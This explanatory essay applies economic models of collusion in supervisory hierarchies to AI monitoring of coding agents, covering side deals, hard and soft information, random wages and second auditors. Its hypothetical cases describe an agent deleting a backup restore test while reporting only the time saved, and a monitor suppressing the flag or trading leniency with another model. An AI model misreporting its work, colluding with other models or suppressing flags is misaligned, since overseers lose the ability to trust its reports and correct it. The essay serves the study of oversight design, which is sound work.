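# Collusion Between Overseers at Different Layers, and How It Is Detected

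## What collusion between layers of oversight is

An overseer is any person, organisation or AI model whose job is to check another's work and report on it. Organisations that handle money, dangerous machinery or powerful software rarely trust a single check, so they arrange several in a chain. One party does the work, a second checks it, and a third checks the checker. Each level in the chain is a layer. People near the top seldom see the work itself and depend on reports from the overseers below them.

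Collusion occurs when an overseer and the party it oversees act together to mislead whoever relies on the overseer. They need no explicit agreement. If a foreman knows that his crew skips a safety check but logs that all went well because the crew makes his days easier, he is colluding with them, even if they have never discussed it.

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Tirole (1985) reduced the problem to three parties: a principal who wants the work done but cannot watch it, a supervisor who watches it, and an agent who does it. In one of his examples they are a manager, a foreman and a worker, and in another they are a government, its defence department and a defence contractor. In AI, "agent" more narrowly means a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools.

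### A stack in a firm and a stack in an AI company

In a factory, the lowest layer is the worker, who passes finished parts to a supervisor. The supervisor inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. Senior managers collect these reports and tell the board how the business is doing against its plans and what risks it faces. Larger firms also have people who check the managers.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, describes this arrangement in its Three Lines Model. In the version used until this year, the first line consists of the managers and staff who do the work and manage its risks. Specialists in fields such as compliance or information security form the second line and report on whether the firm's controls are adequate. They belong to management, and the IIA concedes that they are never fully independent of it. Internal audit, the third line, reports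 its findings to both management and the board, and the board is responsible for hiring and firing its head. A July 2026 revision kept this core structure, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). Outside the firm, an external auditor examines the accounts and gives shareholders an opinion on them. A regulator reads the firm's filings and that opinion, and can open its own inspection.

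An AI company that uses agents to write its software has a similar stack. The agent completes a programming task and leaves behind the changed code and a log of its actions. A monitor, an AI model that reads another AI system's actions or outputs, goes through the log and raises flags. A flag is an overseer's report that something is wrong. Human reviewers read the flagged sessions, decide which ones matter and inform the company's leadership. OpenAI runs such a system on its own coding agents. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's models, and reviews sessions after they end. It analyses the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

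Outside evaluators form the outermost layer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's assignment comes close to auditing the monitor, because it will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it "confirmatory assessment" when outsiders examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions are sound. Other outside assessments use independent methods from the start.

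These evaluators pass their findings upward in published reports, with limits on what they can include. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which provide for two public reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted from them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Some evaluators have worked under tighter rules. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that contract language already in use can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

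Each layer in both stacks passes up much less than it receives. The layers exist to do this, because no board could read every inspection sheet and no safety team could read every log. But it also means that an omission low in the stack may leave no trace in what the people at the top read.

### A missing flag and its four causes

Suppose a company asks an agent to make its nightly backup run faster. The agent deletes the step that tests whether the backup can be restored, which halves the running time, and its summary mentions only the time saved. A monitor reads the whole session, including the deletion, but doesn't flag it. If a backup can't be restored, the company will find out only when it needs it.

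A suppressed flag is one that the monitor had grounds to raise but withheld. The human reviewer learns only that no flag came. Economic models of supervision contain the same ambiguity. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (Wu, 2010) restates the later version of Tirole's model, in which the supervisor receives a signal *s* that is either θ, the true productivity of the work being supervised, or ∅, meaning that the supervisor observed nothing. The supervisor then files a report *r*. If *s* = ∅, the report must also be ∅, because the supervisor cannot invent verifiable evidence. If *s* = θ, the supervisor may report either θ or ∅. A principal who receives ∅ therefore cannot tell from the report alone whether the supervisor observed nothing or withheld θ.

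The missing flag on the backup could have come from a side deal, a hidden exchange in which the overseen party rewards the overseer for silence. Tirole thought that most such rewards take forms other than money, because a principal who discovers a bribe can use it as evidence. Workers can reward a foreman by not striking or complaining. Defence contractors can hire the civil servants they once dealt with and say they wanted the talent. Two AI models that took turns as agent and monitor could in principle trade leniency by letting each other's work through.

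The parties can also make the deal at different times. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish an agreement to misreport what supervision found from a payment that persuades the supervisor to stop monitoring. Under the second arrangement, the monitor would never have examined the backup session, so there would be collusion but no finding to suppress.

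Loyalty or sympathy can keep an overseer silent even when it expects no reward. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their employees and that it was very hard to get information from them about their own shops. This kind of silence is hard to separate from a side deal, because Tirole counts affection and respect among the hidden rewards, and Crozier's foremen also got a more peaceful workshop. Still, the two call for different responses, since an employer can forbid or outbid a payment but not a friendship. In the backup case, the equivalent would be a monitor that classes the deletion as harmful but lets it pass to protect the agent from a bad evaluation.

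The monitor may also have had the same blind spot as the agent. Correlated error, the tendency of two overseers to miss the same things, can affect a monitor and the agent it reads. If both run on the same underlying model, whatever led the agent to treat the restore test as wasted time may lead the monitor to the same judgement. This is not collusion, though it may resemble it, because it involves no intent and no withheld finding. In experiments on a related fault, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models failed to report risky actions more often when the conversation presented those actions as their own earlier output. They warned that such a failure may not be decisive evidence of scheming, meaning deliberate deception by the model.

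The last cause is negligence. The monitor's operators may have given it too little computing time for a session of that length, or a human overseer in its place may have skimmed the log. Even careful reviewers can miss things when there is too much material. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated with a total of six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged having so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs often lacked key details. An inquiry could miss an important event at that stage without anyone intending to hide it.

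All four causes leave the reviewer with no report, and a remedy for one may do little about the others. A ban on payments will not give a monitor the knowledge it lacks. Replacing the monitor with a second copy of the same model might end a relationship between two particular instances, but the copy would have the same blind spot. A different model might notice the deletion, and more computing time might help a hurried monitor, but extra time would not make a colluding monitor report what it found. Some remedies also conflict. Tirole pointed out that consulting firms, whose staff have only a short relationship with each client, are almost free of hidden rewards but often have limited access to the facts. Outsiders brought in to prevent collusion may therefore miss more problems by honest mistake.

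### What the layer above can observe

The reviewer in the backup case starts with an empty queue. Several other sources of evidence are available to anyone who looks. The most direct is the session log, which still contains the deletion, and a person who read it could recognise the harm without the monitor's help. But the company installed the monitor to do the job of reading every log.

The monitor may have written down its reasoning. If it described the deleted restore test as a danger but no flag was recorded, it probably suppressed the flag rather than making a correlated error, although a fault in the reporting software could produce the same record. The written reasoning would probably not show whether the monitor kept silent because of a deal or out of sympathy. Reasoning that never mentions the test is even less conclusive, because the monitor could have had a blind spot, read too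 hurriedly or kept its reasons out of writing.

A modest fall in the number of flags is weak evidence of collusion, because a less accurate monitor or a better-behaved agent could also cause it. Suppose 100 sessions out of a million contain a harmful change, and an honest monitor catches 90 per cent of them with no false alarms. The reviewer receives 90 flags. If the monitor colludes with the agent and suppresses ten, the reviewer receives 80. But an honest monitor would also send about 80 if the agent had made only 89 harmful changes, or if the monitor caught only 80 per cent of the 100. The reviewer can't tell these cases apart from the count alone, since they know neither the true number of harmful changes nor the true catch rate. A company eager for good news will be tempted to conclude that the agent is behaving better.

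The outcome may eventually become visible, when the company tries to restore its data and fails. Engineers can then trace the fault to the agent's session and ask why the monitor passed it, but by then the damage has happened, and they have traced only this one session.

The overseen party usually knows more than the layer above. In Tirole's analysis, this is one reason a supervisor tends to side with the worker rather than the principal. The worker knows at least how hard he worked, so he can judge whether the supervisor covered for him. The principal would need to see many cases to learn the same thing. The agent that deleted the restore test is in the worker's position. If it can see whether its change went through without an alert, it can tell whether the monitor stayed silent.

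An outside evaluator is even further from the session. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's assessors can receive model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's share includes the behaviours that the monitoring systems flagged. An evaluator who worked only from those flagged behaviours would miss the backup session, because nobody flagged it. Apollo will also get tools and computing power to run its own tests, which could expose a monitor that misses such changes.

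Assessors could also learn about the problem from employees, since someone on the engineering team might have noticed that restore tests had stopped running, but their access to employees is narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Even so, an engineer's passing remark about the backups could easily fail to reach the assessors.

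### Collusion between adjacent layers and within one layer

The backup case, if it is collusion at all, is collusion between adjacent layers, the agent and the monitor directly above it. The same thing can happen higher up if a human reviewer withholds the monitor's flag so that the outside evaluator gets a clean record. Tirole's example of possible collusion between upper tiers is the police and the courts, who deal with each other for years, while each convict passes through once. In that arrangement, the person at the bottom may need protection from the overseers.

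Overseers on the same layer can also collude. Suppose the company has two monitors read every session. If only the first colludes with the agent, the second flags the session, and the reviewer knows to examine it. If the two monitors coordinate, both stay silent, and the reviewer sees agreement, which they would normally take as reassuring. Two monitors with the same blind spot would also both stay silent, without coordinating. A second overseer on the same layer therefore protects against collusion with the layer below only to the extent that the two overseers fail, or cheat, independently of each other.

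### The main countermeasures

Those who rely on an overseer can appoint and pay it themselves, so that it does not depend on the party it checks. They can rotate overseers before favours and friendships build up. They can also keep the overseer and the party it checks uncertain about each other, which makes a side deal harder to make.

A covert test is a planted case whose right answer the tester knows but the overseer does not. If the case is a synthetic bad action, such as a staged deletion of a restore test, it is called a honeypot. An unannounced second measurement, called a backcheck, can verify what a human auditor reported. When several monitors read the same sessions, reviewers can compare the monitors' answers and investigate any disagreements. A company can also have a separate model rewrite messages between layers to remove any hidden signals. Investigators can search reporting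 records for statistical patterns that honest overseers would be unlikely to produce. If an overseer is an AI model, they can also examine the internal states behind its reports.

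## When an overseer gains by staying silent

Economists have worked out in some detail when a side deal is profitable and what it costs to prevent one. Many of them start from Tirole's 1986 model of a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent's output depends on his effort and his working conditions, and he knows both. The principal sees only the output. She can't tell a hard worker on a difficult job from an idle one on an easy job, so she tends to overpay for easy jobs. She hires a supervisor because he sometimes finds out whether the job was easy or difficult.

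### The price of an honest report

Tirole published a simpler version in 1992, which Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, restates in a few formulas. Suppose a job costs a worker either 200 or 100 in effort, and half the jobs are of each kind. The worker knows which kind he has, but the owner doesn't. She wants every job done, so without further information she pays 200 each time, and the worker keeps a surplus of 100 on each easy job. A foreman spots 40 per cent of the easy jobs and can prove they are easy, so he has evidence on 20 per cent of all jobs and none on the rest. When he discloses his evidence, the owner pays the worker 100 instead of 200.

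The worker knows what the foreman has found and can offer him a deal before the report goes in. The worker would lose D = 100 if the foreman disclosed the finding, so he will give up anything up to D for the foreman's silence. Since hidden rewards are seldom money, the foreman may get only a share k of the value the worker gives up. If the worker gives up b, the foreman gains kb.

Now let the owner pay the foreman a reward R for each disclosure and nothing for an empty report. The foreman will stay silent only if kb is more than R, and the worker will pay only if b is less than D. Some bribe suits them both whenever kD is greater than R. To leave no room for a deal, the owner has to set

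R ≥ kD

With D = 100 and k = 0.6, the reward must be at least 60. If the owner offered only 45, the worker could pay a bribe of 80, which would be worth 48 to the foreman, and both would be better off. With a reward of 60, no bribe would make both better off. The owner pays the reward on the 20 per cent of jobs where the foreman has evidence, so preventing collusion costs her an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 per job.

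In return she saves 100 in wages on each of those jobs, or 20 per job on average, which leaves her 8 better off than with no foreman. If p is the share of jobs on which he has evidence, her net gain is p(1 − k)D. This gain shrinks as k rises and reaches zero at k = 1, where she has to pay the foreman everything his evidence saves. This follows from the wage setting, in which the owner gains exactly what the worker loses. But a company that learns of a deleted restore test may save its data, which could be worth far more than what the agent loses through disclosure. A reward could then be worth paying even at k = 1.

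The cost of 12 also depends on the owner being unable to recover it. If she could cut the foreman's fixed salary by 12, he would earn the same on average and honest reports would cost her nothing extra. The 1992 version rules this out because his pay may never fall below zero. The 1986 version allows the cut, but the foreman dislikes risk and wants compensation for pay that depends on what he happens to find, so honest reports cost her more the more he dislikes risk.

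*A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, derives k, the friction in side deals, instead of assuming it. In their model, k depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and the supervisor's attitude to risk. An employer who raises the stakes may therefore change k as well as D.

### Hard and soft information

The foreman in this example can hide evidence but can't forge it. Economists call such evidence hard information. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives experimental results as an example of hard information and a subjective assessment as an example of soft information. *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) defines soft information as a signal that the supervisor can report however she likes, whatever she saw. One of its examples is payroll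 fraud, in which a supervisor signs time cards for overtime that nobody worked and the employees give her part of the money.

Figures that look like hard information can turn out to be soft. Baliga quotes the sociologist Melville Dalton, who described a plant where the solution in a series of vats was about three times its ideal strength and flowed at double the expected rate. The chemists took samples every day but used "graphite analysis", meaning they made up the results with a pencil, to report that every point met the laboratory ideal.

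The reward of 60 stops working once the foreman can invent evidence. He can report an easy job every time and collect the 60, or threaten to do so unless the worker pays him. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, found that rewards meant to stop supervisors from taking bribes give them a reason to extort. A principal who fears extortion may therefore do better to allow some bribery, though in their model she should never tolerate extortion. Extortion is worse for incentives because it takes money from someone who did the work, whereas a bribe is at least a cost of shirking.

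Baliga proposed asking the worker too. If he and the foreman both report an easy job, the worker gets 100 and the foreman 60. If both report nothing, the worker gets 200 and the foreman gets nothing. If their reports differ, neither gets paid. A false accusation now earns the foreman nothing unless the worker confirms it, and the worker would lose by doing so. They also gain nothing by hiding an easy job together, because the worker would have to spend all of his extra 100 to make up for the foreman's lost 60. The owner's expected cost is the same as with hard information.

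The scheme is weaker than that result suggests. A worker who admits that the job was easy receives 100 for 100 of effort, which leaves him no better off than if he had refused to work, so he gains nothing by lying but has hardly any reason to confess. A foreman who found nothing earns zero whether the reports match or not, so he could threaten a false accusation without losing anything, while a worker on an easy job would have 100 to lose. Angelucci and Russo point out that Baliga does not consider this kind of opportunism by a supervisor acting alone.

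With hard information, however, collusion may cost the principal nothing. Kessler (2000) reached this result in a model where the supervisor's evidence concerns the agent's effort, according to Angelucci and Russo and to *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2020). Suppose, for example, that good work takes effort that the worker values at 10, and that the overseer finds proof of good work 20 per cent of the time. The owner pays the worker 50 when she sees proof and nothing otherwise, so good work earns him 10 on average, just enough to make up for the effort. A worker who shirks has no reason to buy the overseer's silence, because an empty report earns him nothing. D is therefore zero, and the overseer needs no reward to stay honest. In the foreman's case, D was 100 because an empty report earned the worker the high wage.

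### When tolerating collusion is cheaper

Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, showed that punishing a worker more severely can make side deals harder to prevent. In their model, shareholders use an auditor's report to decide how to treat a manager who knows more than they do. A heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager is willing to pay, which raises the cost of keeping the auditor honest. In the formula, raising D from 100 to 300 raises the necessary reward from 60 to 180. Kofman and Lawarree found that the shareholders should stop short of maximum deterrence even if punishments could be unlimited and audits cost nothing. But they also found that auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose, so the punishment should not be too light either. The best contract may include occasional random audits by outsiders.

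Allowing collusion is sometimes cheaper than preventing it. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), the principal can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. If she offers a reward for disclosure, she also pays it to honest auditors who would have disclosed anyway. Without a reward, the dishonest auditors take bribes to stay silent, and the manager has less to fear from an audit.

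Suppose that 90 per cent of auditors are honest and that, as in the example above, 20 of every 100 cases contain evidence. To deter collusion in all 20, the principal pays 20 × 60 = 1,200. If she pays nothing, the honest auditors still disclose 18 cases, and she loses two. Deterrence is therefore worth paying for only if each lost case costs her more than 600. This calculation leaves out the effect on managers, who may behave worse when some auditors can be bribed. Still, Kofman and Lawarree found that tolerating collusion is always optimal once the punishment is high enough. A severe punishment makes bribes expensive to outbid, while the chance of meeting an honest auditor still frightens the manager.

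The calculation changes if a single suppressed flag could be disastrous. If each lost case costs 100,000, the principal should pay the 1,200. The argument for tolerating collusion is strongest where violations are frequent and each does limited damage, as with padded expense claims.

Che, Huang and Zhang found another reason to tolerate bribes, which is that they can correct an overseer's mistakes. They model two agents who work as a team under one supervisor. With probability λ she sees accurately who worked, and otherwise her information is random. If λ = 0.6, someone who worked appears to have shirked 20 per cent of the time. A principal who acts on such reports has to pay the agents extra for the risk of undeserved punishment. If the principal tolerates bribes, an agent who worked can pay the supervisor to replace a false report with a true one, but an agent who shirked can also pay her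 to report that he worked.

According to Che and colleagues, the principal gains from tolerating collusion when the supervisor is moderately accurate. A very accurate supervisor makes few mistakes for bribes to correct, and the principal does better without a very inaccurate one. Even with a moderately accurate supervisor, the principal should allow collusion with only one agent and prevent collusion that includes both. The benefit disappears when there is only one agent, so it doesn't justify tolerating collusion in that case.

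### Deals made early and deals made in ignorance

The foreman's bribe comes after he has found something. Bac and Kucuksenel also studied bribes that pay a supervisor to stop looking. They concluded that the principal can ignore these earlier deals if supervision is cheap and likely to produce evidence. Otherwise she has to widen the gap between what she pays the supervisor for evidence and what she pays for an empty report.

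Suppose, in the worked example, that looking for evidence costs the foreman 2 per job. He expects to find it 20 per cent of the time, so with a reward of R, looking earns him 0.2R − 2 on average. The worker expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20 if the foreman looks, and so can offer him up to 20 not to. A bribe of 20 is worth 12 to the foreman, so he will keep looking only if 0.2R − 2 is at least 12, which means R must be at least 70. The reward of 60 would stop him from hiding evidence he already had, but he would accept payment not to search for it. If searching were free, 60 would be enough.

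Early deals can also help the principal. Angelucci and Russo found that when information about an agent's effort is soft, a supervisor who can make deals only after the agent has acted is useless. By then she can't influence the work, so she and the agent settle on whatever reports pay best. If she can also make a deal before the work starts, she has a reason to care how it turns out. The principal can reward both of them when the project succeeds, and the supervisor then gains by promising not to extort the agent later, because he works harder if he trusts her. With hard information, it makes no difference whether the supervisor arrives before or after the work.

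Both results can hold because the deals concern different things. In Bac and Kucuksenel's case, the agent buys less scrutiny, while in Angelucci and Russo's, he gets an assurance that makes effort worthwhile. The second case depends on a public sign of success that the principal can pay for. A faster backup would be a poor sign because the agent can produce it by deleting the restore test.

So far the foreman has known exactly what his silence was worth. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, studied a supervisor who has only a clue about the agent's costs. In a simplified case, disclosure would cost half the agents 100 and the other half 40, and the supervisor can't tell them apart. If he asks for 40 to stay silent, every agent pays. He does better asking for 100, which brings in 50 on average, but then half the deals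 fall through.

The principal benefits from these failures. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that supervision has value as long as the agent knows something that the supervisor doesn't. If the supervisor knows the agent's costs exactly, the two can always agree on the most profitable lie, so they in effect become a single party and the supervisor is useless to the principal. A supervisor with no information is also useless, so the best accuracy is somewhere in between. In Tirole's model with hard information, by contrast, the foreman's evidence reveals the worker's costs exactly, and the foreman remains useful as long as k is below 1.

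The same paper finds, surprisingly, that the principal does equally well whether she contracts with both the supervisor and the agent or pays the supervisor and lets him hire the agent. This result is sensitive to the paper's assumptions. Celik (2001) changed what the supervisor observes and found that contracting with both could do better, and Angelucci and Russo found the same for hidden effort. An employer should therefore be wary of relying on this result to let a supervisor control the agent's pay.

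### How far this reaches AI overseers

These results are deduced from assumptions, so they apply to AI overseers only as far as the assumptions do. The collusion-proof reward requires an overseer that values the reward. A foreman values his 60 because he can spend it, but a deployed monitor isn't paid. The nearest equivalent is training, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can give high scores for correct flags, but this shapes the monitor's general tendencies and need not produce a monitor that weighs R against kD in each later case. Developers also have to know which flags are correct before they can score them, and planted cases can help with this.

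The inequality is still useful for spotting bad training arrangements. Suppose developers train a monitor and an agent together, and an accepted task adds 100 to the agent's score and 60 to the monitor's. The monitor then gains 60 by staying silent, even without a bribe, and a correct flag has to add at least as much to its score to offset this. The developers have created this incentive themselves, and they can remove it by scoring the monitor only on the accuracy of its flags.

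If two AI models trade leniency by swapping roles, k depends on how likely each is to return a favour. If a favour is worth 100 and has a 60 per cent chance of being returned, the expected return is 60, so k = 0.6. An operator can push k towards zero by never swapping the roles or by removing whatever the two models could use to recognise each other. Employers can rarely control human relationships this closely, so the theory may be easier to apply to machines in this respect.

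Copies of the same AI model complicate this. Courts won't enforce a side deal, so people rely on trust and repeated dealings. A monitor that keeps no memory between sessions can't punish a broken promise, but a monitor and an agent that are copies of each other may not need promises if each can predict how the other will act. A monitor that is a copy of the agent may also be good at guessing what the agent would give for the monitor's silence, which would remove some of the ignorance that makes deals fall through in Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' economic model. Economic theory can't settle whether current AI models reason this way about side deals, so that has to be tested.

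Reviewers can often verify what an overseer reports. A monitor that reports the deleted restore test can quote the line in the session log, and a reviewer can check it in a minute. Rewarding such flags carries little risk of false accusations as long as someone does check them. A flag that calls the agent's reasoning evasive is much harder to verify, and a large reward for it could produce a monitor that flags all reasoning as evasive.

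The theory loses most of its force if the monitor simply wants what the agent wants. Suppose that the monitor behaves as though the agent's escape from a flag were worth 80 to it. Nobody needs to pay it anything, so making bribes costly has no effect. Even at k = 0, a reward of 60 won't bring out the flag. In general, if the monitor places a value A on the agent's escape, the condition becomes

R ≥ A + kD

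If the monitor places no value on the reward R, no amount of it will be enough to make the monitor report. The monitor and agent then act as one party, much like the merged pair in Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, except that they do so because they share preferences, not because they have reached a perfect bargain.

The distinction between hiding evidence and forging it still holds. In the backup case, the company treats silence as approval, so a monitor that wants to protect the agent only has to say nothing. The company could reverse the rule and accept the change only if the monitor points to a log entry showing that the restore test ran. Silence would then hurt the agent, so a sympathetic monitor would have a reason to produce the evidence if it existed. It couldn't produce evidence of a test that never ran, provided that neither it nor the agent could alter the log. This is the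 same reversal that made D zero in the example of pay for proven work, and it works even if the monitor doesn't care about a reward. But the company has to know in advance what proof to ask for, and no log entry can prove that the agent did nothing else harmful.

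## Keeping overseer and overseen uncertain about each other

A side deal can fall through when one party has to guess what it is worth to the other, as the supervisor did in Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model. An employer can cause such failures by hiding from the agent what the overseer stands to lose. The agent may then offer too small a bribe and be reported.

### A secret wage for the inspector

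Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, calculated how much this could save. In one example, an environmental agency sends an inspector to a factory that can gain by dumping waste illegally. The inspector sees whether it has. If he reports dumping, the factory faces a penalty. If he takes a bribe and destroys the evidence, the agency can no longer punish the factory, but it may still discover that his report was false, perhaps through a spot check or a tip. It then fires him and he loses his wage.

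Suppose that dumping gains the factory 50, the penalty is 100, and the agency discovers half of all false reports. Let *w* be how much more the inspector earns than he would in his next-best job. He expects to lose 0.5*w* by lying, so he accepts any bribe larger than that. If the factory knows *w*, it can offer him just enough, and dumping stops being profitable only when 0.5*w* reaches 50. The agency therefore has to pay him 100 more than his next-best job would. If inspectors never took bribes, it could pay them nothing extra, because the penalty alone would deter the factory.

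Now suppose the agency pays half its inspectors 100 and the other half nothing, and the factory can't tell which kind it has. A token bribe satisfies only the unpaid half. The other half report the dumping, so the factory expects to lose 0.5 × 100 = 50, which cancels its gain. A bribe just above 50 satisfies every inspector but uses up the whole gain. Dumping is unprofitable either way, and the average wage has fallen from 100 to 50.

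The agency saves even more if it spreads wages over the whole range. Let *G* be the gain from dumping, *L* the penalty and *q* the chance that the agency discovers a false report. In the cheapest scheme, the share of inspectors who earn *w* or less is

F(w) = (L − G) / (L − qw), for w between 0 and G/q

Every bribe up to *G* then leaves the factory with no profit from dumping. In the example, half the inspectors earn nothing, two-thirds earn 50 or less, and the average wage is about 31. Ortner and Chassang report that random wages save more than 50 per cent whenever the penalty is at least twice the gain.

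For real-world evidence, Ortner and Chassang offer an illustration, Operation Ampscam, in which New York police posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to pay them to approve poor work. A contractor had to choose between a bribe large enough to tempt anyone and a smaller one that an undercover officer would refuse. The case fits the model, but they give no figures for bribes or bad work before and after the operation, so it can't confirm the saving.

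### When random wages backfire

Inspectors may already differ in ways the factory can't see. Some have a stronger conscience than others, and lying bothers them even if nobody finds out. Adding random wages can then make bribery easier.

Suppose a factory offers each inspector a bribe of 60 to lie, and each expects to lose 30 in wages by lying. An inspector accepts if the net gain of 30 outweighs his scruples. If most inspectors are scrupulous, so that the share who would lie for a net gain of *x* is (*x*/100)², 9 per cent accept. If the agency instead sets the expected loss at 10 for half of them and 50 for the other half, the acceptance rates are 25 and 1 per cent, which raises the average to 13 per cent. But if most inspectors have few scruples, so that the share is √(*x*/100), the same change reduces acceptance from 55 to 51 per cent.

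An agency seldom knows which case it is in, and it can't tell from the total number of reports, since a rise could mean either more dumping or fewer successful bribes. Ortner and Chassang propose comparing inspectors who work under the same scheme at different wages. Factories can't tell these inspectors apart, so they treat them alike. Suppose inspectors on three equally spaced wages report dumping on 6, 10 and 16 per cent of visits, from the lowest wage to the highest. The lowest and highest groups average 11 per cent, more than the middle group's 10, so moving a few inspectors from the middle wage to the other two would reduce dumping at no extra cost. The method works only for small changes, because factories adjust their bribes after large ones.

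It also assumes that inspectors respond only to their own incentives. If they resent unequal pay, they may all become easier to bribe. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest varying how closely the agency checks each inspector's reports, since closer checking does not harm an honest inspector.

### A second auditor who may or may not come

An employer can also keep people uncertain about whether another check will follow. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) assumes that the principal has no auditor she can trust, so she must make two untrustworthy ones police each other.

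In the simplest version, she sends both auditors at once. Suppose a manager is hiding a profit of 100. Each auditor finds proof and can either report it or take a bribe to hide it. If their reports differ, the honest auditor gets a reward of 60 and the liar gets a punishment equivalent to losing 70. The manager won't spend more than his 100, so he can offer each auditor at most 50. The table shows what each auditor gains beyond normal pay, with the first auditor's result first.

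| | Second auditor reports the profit | Second auditor hides it |
|---|---|---|
| **First auditor reports the profit** | 0, 0 | 60, −20 |
| **First auditor hides it** | −20, 60 | 50, 50 |

If the second auditor hides the profit, the first earns 60 by reporting it and 50 by hiding it. If the second reports it, the first earns 0 by reporting it and loses 20 by hiding it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each auditor does better by reporting whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both hid the profit. The arrangement works as long as the reward and the punishment are both larger than the bribe.

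A second overseer may add little without a reward for exposing the first. Ortner and Chassang (2016), in an earlier version of their paper, found that bribing two inspectors whose wages are known costs a factory no more than bribing one with twice as much to lose. These inspectors receive no bonus for exposing a colleague, so an inspector whose partner has taken a bribe has no extra reason to refuse one.

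Sending two auditors every time is expensive. Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the principal could send the second only sometimes, after a clean first report, without telling either auditor whether he was first or second. Even a heavy punishment can't make up for the rarer checks if every auditor expects the others to take bribes, because then nobody is exposed and the punishment is never imposed.

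Suppose a second auditor comes after half of all clean reports. If everyone takes bribes, an auditor sent to the firm has a one-in-three chance of being the second. Reporting the truth earns him 60 ÷ 3 = 20 on average, so he does better with any bribe above 20, and the manager can afford up to 67 per auditor. Telling every second auditor his position doesn't help either. He will want 60, which the manager can pay, and the first auditor will then accept almost anything because he knows the second will take the bribe.

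The solution is to tell the second auditor his position only some of the time and keep the manager from knowing when. An auditor who learns that he is second knows that the first one lied, and won't take a bribe smaller than the reward for exposing him. Suppose the principal raises the reward to 90 and informs half of the second auditors. A quarter of dishonest managers meet an informed auditor and lose their profit. On average, a dishonest manager keeps 75 and pays 1.25 bribes, so he can afford 60 for each. If *P* is the punishment, an uninformed auditor will want at least 18 + 0.2*P*, because someone may now expose him. The manager can't afford that once *P* exceeds 210. He also can't afford to pay every second auditor the full 90.

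Kofman and Lawarrée suggested this arrangement for the US tax agency, which by law can't show tax returns to outside auditors. The arrangement requires that the two auditors never communicate, which is more realistic in a large organisation with many auditors to choose from.

### Protecting an informant with a noisy response

An agent can also keep an overseer quiet with threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, studied an agent who can't see what the overseer reported but can see whether the principal opens an investigation. If the principal investigates after every report and never otherwise, an investigation proves that the overseer informed on the agent. The agent can therefore threaten severe retaliation after any investigation. The overseer then stays silent, so no investigation follows and the agent never has to carry out the threat.

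The principal can make the threat more burdensome for the agent by sometimes investigating without a report. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's numerical settings, a corrupt agent gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if he is investigated. The overseer gains 4 from an investigation she asked for and 1 from one she didn't. The agent loses 20 for each unit of harm he does to her. Their formulas imply that the principal should investigate half of the agents whom overseers report and about 5 per cent of the rest.

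To silence the overseer under this policy, the agent has to threaten her with about 4.3 units of harm, and carrying out the threat would lower his own payoff by 87. If she stays silent, an investigation still opens 5 per cent of the time, and he has to carry out the threat then too. The investigation itself lowers his payoff by another 10, so he expects to lose about 5 overall, which is all he gains from corruption. If he lets her report him instead, he has a 50 per cent chance of losing 10, so his expected loss is also 5.

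The overseer's protection depends on the ratio between the rates at which the principal investigates reported and unreported agents. If she acted on every report, she would have to investigate about 10 per cent of unreported agents to give the overseer the same protection. Acting on only half the reports halves the number of honest agents she investigates.

Random investigations that hurt honest agents make honesty less attractive, so corruption may rise. A malicious overseer can also use random investigations as cover for false accusations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise principals to start with enough random investigations that people begin to complain, and then to raise both rates together.

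Anonymous reporting is often no substitute. If two police officers patrol together and one reports the other, the reported officer can tell who did it. In a later version of the paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite studies by Kaplan and colleagues in which stronger guarantees of anonymity did not make people more willing to report.

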